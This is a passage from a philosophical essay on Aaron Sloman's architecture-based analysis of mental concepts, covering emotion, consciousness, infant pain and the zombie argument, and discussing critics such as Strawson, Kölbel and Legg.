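Ryle wanted to "rectify" logical geography, not just record how people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his work with Bertrand Russell's attempts to find the logical form behind misleading grammar. For example, "The present King of France is bald" looks like a statement about a particular man. Russell analysed it as the claim that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald, which is false because there is no such king. Ryle might therefore seem to have been looking beneath ordinary language already.

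But Ryle corrected what philosophers say about our concepts and left the concepts themselves much as they were. In the second town, he could have shown a confused philosopher that thoughtfulness is not a further component alongside planning and reviewing. He would not have told the townspeople that robots can also review their trips without ever planning them. Sloman does go further here, because finding that out requires studying the designs, and this adds to what we know, which Ryle said he did not intend to do.

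Ordinary speakers sometimes run into new possibilities too. Surrogacy with another woman's egg separated giving birth from providing the egg, which had always gone together in a mother. One legal system could now define the mother as the woman who gives birth, and another as the woman who provided the egg. A follower of Ryle can describe the old concept and both of the new ones. Sloman wants to look for such separations in advance, by asking which capabilities of a mind could occur without which others.

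### Can anyone describe a topography without concepts?

Describing a topography requires concepts, and different concepts give different descriptions. The example has six kinds of robot only because it treats planning as a single capability. An engineer who separated planning a route from planning a timetable would count twelve kinds and 4,096 possible groups. This makes it doubtful that a topography exists independently of the concepts used to describe it.

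Sloman concedes much of this. He says that we lack good concepts for describing and comparing designs and the requirements they meet, and that researchers often use the same word for different things. He admits that even "information", on which his whole approach depends, is partly indeterminate. In his paper on metacognition, he also accepts that comparing designs will inevitably involve conceptual analysis. The later method therefore needs the earlier one, but applies it to designers' vocabulary as well as to everyday words.

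The distinction can survive these concessions, because to show that two geographies fit one topography, we only have to describe the possibilities without the concept in dispute, not without any concepts at all. We can describe all six robots without the word "thoughtful", just as a chemist can describe jadeite and nephrite without the word "jade". The engineer who distinguishes twelve kinds doesn't contradict the one who distinguishes six, since either can say which of the twelve belong to each of the six.

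This is harder to do for human minds. If engineers disagree about whether a robot keeps records, they can look at its program, but nobody has such a program for a human being. Words such as "plan", "remember" and "review" also come from everyday talk about people, so a theorist who uses them to describe the human architecture may bring in the concepts that are in dispute. The theorist could then mistake another logical geography for the logical topography of the human mind.

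## How do architectures change questions about emotion, consciousness and pain?

Everyday words such as "understand", "emotion" and "conscious" also have no exact boundaries. They express what Sloman calls cluster concepts. Each refers to an ill-defined group of capabilities, and no agreed subset is necessary or sufficient for the concept to apply. Sloman gives the example of someone with brain damage who has lost some of the abilities that go into understanding language. If she had lost all of them, everyone would agree that she no longer understands. But suppose she can follow a simple request, though not a story. English speakers have never had to decide how many abilities are enough, so there may be no correct answer to whether she really understands language.

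Sloman thinks it is also a mistake to treat understanding as a matter of degree. He expects many small jumps between minds that understand nothing and minds that understand as adults do, because a program can't contain half of a conditional instruction and a species can go through only a finite number of generations. He sees no reason to treat any one jump as the boundary. Describing the cases in between is still useful. Sloman contrasts a patient who still follows events but no longer cares about them with one who cares but can't tell what is going on, and the two may need different treatment.

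### Three layers

Sloman uses an architecture to generate such descriptions systematically. He and his colleagues at Birmingham studied a family of architectures with at least three layers, which run at the same time but probably evolved at very different times. Reactive mechanisms, the oldest, respond automatically to triggers. Deliberative mechanisms can represent situations that don't exist, compare possible actions and form plans. Meta-management, the newest layer, monitors, evaluates and can partly redirect what happens in the other layers. A driver uses reactive mechanisms when she brakes for a dog, and deliberative ones when she works out a way round a closed road. She uses meta-management when she notices that she has been brooding over a quarrel and turns her attention back to the traffic.

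Two other components matter for emotion. An alarm system receives signals from all parts of the architecture and can interrupt any of them. Because it must act quickly, it matches patterns instead of reasoning, so it sometimes makes mistakes. An attention filter protects planning and self-monitoring from too many interruptions. Its threshold varies, so a noise that would distract someone reading a newspaper may not distract her while landing a plane.

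### Fear, apprehension and grief

Sloman then asks what kinds of disturbance each layer makes possible. Primary emotions, such as many kinds of fear, need only the reactive layer, perhaps with an alarm system. When a large animal charges, the alarm system detects a pattern that signals danger and makes the body freeze or run, without any part of the architecture having to represent what will happen next.

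Secondary emotions also need the deliberative layer. A woman waiting for a medical result may imagine bad news and become apprehensive, although she can see and hear nothing threatening. Her own "what if" reasoning sets off the disturbance. If the news is good, she feels relief, which depends on comparing what happened with what might have happened.

Tertiary emotions need meta-management as well. A grieving man tries to read a report and finds himself thinking about his dead daughter. He turns back to the report, and soon he is thinking about her again. On Sloman's account, he has partly lost control of his attention because the filter is failing to keep out thoughts that arise elsewhere in his mind. Infatuation and humiliation are also tertiary emotions.

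So an animal that lacks a layer can't have the emotions that depend on it. If a fly has only reactive mechanisms, it can't be apprehensive, because it can't represent a danger it isn't sensing. An animal with no meta-management can't lose control of its attention as the grieving man does, because it never had that kind of control. Sloman suspects that insects lack the deliberative layer and that rats may lack meta-management, but only research on the animals can show whether he is right.

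These definitions don't make the everyday word "fear" any more definite. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) considers a woodlouse that rolls into a ball when touched, and doubts that our concept of fear is definite enough to say whether the woodlouse is afraid. One could define fear very generally, as a state in which mechanisms detect a need to avoid something harmful. But he thinks it would then be misleading to call fear a "basic emotion", because an insect, a rabbit and a person could all be in that state without sharing any particular mechanism.

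Thinking about architectures also helps expose a mistaken argument about what emotions are for. In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources, in a fast-changing environment, would need mechanisms that made emotional states possible. Many readers took them to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman replies that a side effect of a necessary mechanism need not itself be necessary. He finds the same error in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that, because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotions and intelligence, intelligence requires emotions. The damage could impair both by disrupting a mechanism they share, even if intelligence doesn't need emotions.

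### From emotion to perturbance

Sloman developed the account of grief with Ian Wright and Luc Beaudoin in a 1996 paper. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance* (2026), Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest, uses "mental perturbance" for a condition in which insistent concerns capture and disrupt a person's executive control over time. He traces the concept to Sloman and Croucher, who at first called it emotion. An unsolved chess problem can keep someone awake in much the same way as grief, and the new name lets us describe this without deciding whether to call it an emotion.

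Beaudoin complains that most theories of emotion ignore this loss of control. He considers perturbance one of the key concepts for understanding the human mind, though he concedes that it doesn't have the rigour or maturity of Newton's laws. The philosopher Margaret Boden gave a more measured assessment in her commentary on the 1996 paper, which Beaudoin reprints. She thought the paper showed, at least in outline, how grief is possible and what sort of information-processing system a mind must be to grieve. Sloman had put this kind of explanation at the centre of science in 1978. But implementation had only begun, so nobody could yet say that a program built to this design would behave as the theory predicted.

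Boden expected critics to object that the paper deliberately set consciousness aside. She defended the omission, partly because bereaved people themselves often describe grief in terms of what they can't stop thinking or doing, and partly because philosophers did not yet understand consciousness, which she called a "mixed bag of related concepts".

### Is a sleepwalker conscious?

Sloman's example of a sleepwalker supports Boden's description. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs, and anyone who sees things around them must be conscious. But she is also asleep, and people who are asleep are unconscious. Each of these claims seems obvious, yet together they imply that she is both conscious and unconscious. Nightmares raise the same difficulty, since many people say both that sleepers are unconscious and that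 nobody can be frightened of a lion in a dream without being conscious.

We could avoid the contradiction by deciding that seeing doesn't require consciousness, but someone else could equally decide that sleepwalkers are conscious. Sloman concludes that we have a family of intuitive notions of consciousness rather than a single one. He recommends replacing questions about consciousness with questions about particular capabilities.

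Some of these questions come from the three layers. An organism with only reactive mechanisms can be aware of its surroundings and its body, in the sense that it has enough information to respond suitably. Deliberative mechanisms add awareness of what might happen, and meta-management adds awareness of one's own mental states. We can then ask whether the sleepwalker can plan another way out if the door is locked, and whether she can notice that she is confused. If she can use the handle but do neither of these things, we can say so without contradicting ourselves.

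Even the concept of "self-awareness" needs to be subdivided. A program that checks whether two stored numbers are equal uses information about its own state, so on a loose definition nearly every program is self-aware. Sloman reserves "non-trivial introspection" for systems that observe their own processes as they run, describe them in general terms, and keep the descriptions for later use. Such a system could record that it was no closer to solving a problem than an hour earlier.

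### Which kinds of pain can an infant feel?

People who argue about whether a foetus or newborn can feel pain often disagree about what would count as evidence. Some point to how a foetus moves, and others to its nerves and brain. Sloman suggests asking instead whether infants at a given stage can have pain of type P5, P27 or P34, where a specified architecture makes each type possible. Researchers would work out which kinds of pain different architectures support and then investigate which architecture infants have at each age.

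The labels are placeholders, and Sloman doesn't describe the types, but his layers suggest what some of them might be. In one type, an injury makes the infant pull its foot away and has no other effect. In another, the injury also disrupts feeding and sleep for hours. Dread of the next injection would need deliberative mechanisms, and trying and failing to think about something else would need meta-management. A newborn might have some of these kinds of pain and not others.

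Sloman concludes that if newborns lack the mechanisms that underlie what we normally call suffering, they may be incapable of suffering, and perhaps of being contented too. He admits that this may seem "obnoxious". Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that such young babies did not feel pain as adults do. Evidence that a baby can't dread an injection would not show that the injection doesn't hurt. A doctor who knew which kinds of pain a newborn's architecture supports would be better informed, but she would still have to judge which of them are bad enough to require treatment.

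### Why behaviour and brains don't settle the matter

It is also difficult to find out which architecture an infant or an animal has. Sloman warns that neither observable behaviour nor physical structure always reveals which virtual machine is present, and that no test is guaranteed to give the right answer.

Behaviour can mislead because different mechanisms may produce the same actions. A reactive system that has evolved or learned enough responses may act just like one that plans. Most processes in a complex virtual machine also have no direct effect on behaviour. Physical structure can mislead too, because very different hardware can run the same virtual machine, and the same sequence of operations in a computer's processor can belong to different processes in different virtual machines, depending on the context. Sloman thinks this could make nonsense of the search for the neural correlates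 of consciousness, the brain events that go with conscious experience.

He still sees uses for evidence. Researchers can combine what they know about evolution, brain damage and the limits of different designs with what people report about their own thinking. They can also look for situations where two designs would behave differently. For example, an animal that relies on stored responses is likely to fail at a problem unlike any that it or its ancestors have met, while one that plans may solve it. A single success could be luck, but repeated success with new problems would be good evidence of planning. A similar test for an infant's pain is harder to think of because newborns can do so little.

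### Does Sloman change the subject?

Parents who want to know whether their newborn is in pain may feel that a question about type P27 is not the one they asked. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar complaint in 1963 about Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague concepts with exact ones that would be fruitful in science. Strawson said that laying down rules for scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

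Kölbel (2021), in *Varieties of Conceptual Analysis*, presents this complaint as one half of a dilemma. If philosophers study the concepts people actually use, they are asking an empirical question, and it is unclear how imaginary cases could answer it. If they define the concepts themselves, they can work out what follows from the definitions, but the results may have nothing to do with the original problem. Kölbel answers that empirical and a priori methods complement each other.

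In 2004 Sloman recommended working from architectures to concepts and also from familiar states, such as grief and infatuation, to the architectures they require. This keeps his account of grief close to what people ordinarily mean by the word, because a bereaved person can recognise the loss of control he describes. He can also say that some questions have no answer as they stand because their concepts are indeterminate. Showing this addresses the original question, and Strawson could hardly object to it in principle.

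The reply works less well for consciousness. In 2002 Sloman expected a good theory to extend and refine our concepts of mind instead of replacing them. By 2010 he held that "consciousness" was so ill-defined that the only reason to discuss it was to show why it is "worthless in scientific contexts". The two claims are compatible up to a point, since he had already said in 2002 that many questions about consciousness were ill-defined, and even in 2010 he allowed that the adjective "conscious" is useful in conversation and in medicine. He also kept using the word "consciousness" for more specific types. He imagines a disembodied mathematician who is excited when a proof is nearly complete and anxious when it begins to look flawed, and proposes to say that this mathematician has consciousness of types C88 and C93.

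But in 2010 Sloman no longer expected any of the new concepts to correspond to the old notion of consciousness. Someone who asks whether the mathematician is conscious probably wants to know whether it experiences anything at all. Telling them that it has type C88 doesn't help unless Sloman can show that there is no further question.

### Zombies

Many philosophers think there is a further question of why sensations accompany the processing in our brains and why they feel as they do. David Chalmers calls this the hard problem. Philosophers often raise it by imagining a zombie, a being that functions exactly as we do but has no experiences. If zombies are even conceivable, a complete account of how we function seems to leave experience out.

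Sloman replies that the idea of a zombie is plausible only while its description remains vague. The zombie must behave like us and also have all our internal states and processes, including those that never affect behaviour. When it looks at a sunset, it must attend to the colours, compare them with others it remembers, want the sight to continue, and notice that it can't put what it sees into words. Sloman holds that once someone has described all this in full, the claim that something might still be missing becomes incomprehensible.

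In 2010 he put the argument in terms of design. He imagined engineers who specify every feature of human minds, including all our dispositions to think, want, like and remember, but leave out consciousness, and build a working system to that specification. Sloman can't see what they could then add that would make any difference. He compares the missing item to the speed at which the whole universe is moving left, when every instrument that could detect the motion is moving with it. In his reply to commentaries on the 2010 paper, he compared the hard problem to asking whether a place is the same place it was an hour ago, without saying relative to what.

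These comparisons show that a question can seem meaningful when it isn't, but they don't show that the hard problem is such a question. We can explain what is wrong with the question about the universe, because motion is relative to something else and the universe has nothing outside it. Sloman would need a similar explanation of what is wrong with asking whether the zombie feels anything. Chalmers could say that he understands the full description and can still conceive of the experience being absent.

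In *Engineering Philosophy*, a commentary on Sloman's 2010 paper, Legg expects Chalmers to say that Sloman begs the question, but asks what further question there could be. Chalmers would then have to state that question, and he would answer that he already has. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

### Legg on coffee-makers and philosophers

Legg is more interested in Sloman's method, which she compares with engineering. David Hume divided knowledge into relations between ideas, which we can discover by thinking, and matters of fact, which we learn from experience. Legg thinks engineers do something that fits neither description when they map a "design space", the range of possible designs for a thing and how their features interact. To find the best coffee-maker, they have to build some and taste the coffee. But they also learn how water temperature, fineness of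 grind and the machine's materials must fit together, and in the process they acquire concepts, such as "espresso" and "crema", that nobody could have anticipated.

This comparison explains why Sloman doesn't survey ordinary people about what they mean by "consciousness", as some experimental philosophers would. A survey of people who had only ever boiled coffee in a pot would not have produced the concept of crema. However, engineers can test a design by tasting the coffee, and there is no equally simple way to check whether a design for a mind produces experience.

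Sloman does propose another kind of test, which is to design a robot that could notice facts about itself that it would naturally describe as qualia, the felt qualities of experience. A robot of the same design should also be able to decide, after studying philosophy, physics or psychology, that talk of qualia is nonsense. The design would then explain how people come to hold each view, and Sloman hopes it would show what is right and wrong in both.

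Legg doubts that we can always trace philosophical disagreements to the design of the minds involved. Some may depend on accidents, such as where a philosopher went to graduate school. Sloman's test allows for this, since his robots start with the same design and come to disagree because of what happens to them later. But the more such accidents explain a disagreement, the less we can learn from the design about who is right. If two robots disagree about whether qualia exist because their teachers did, a complete description of their common design would not settle the dispute.
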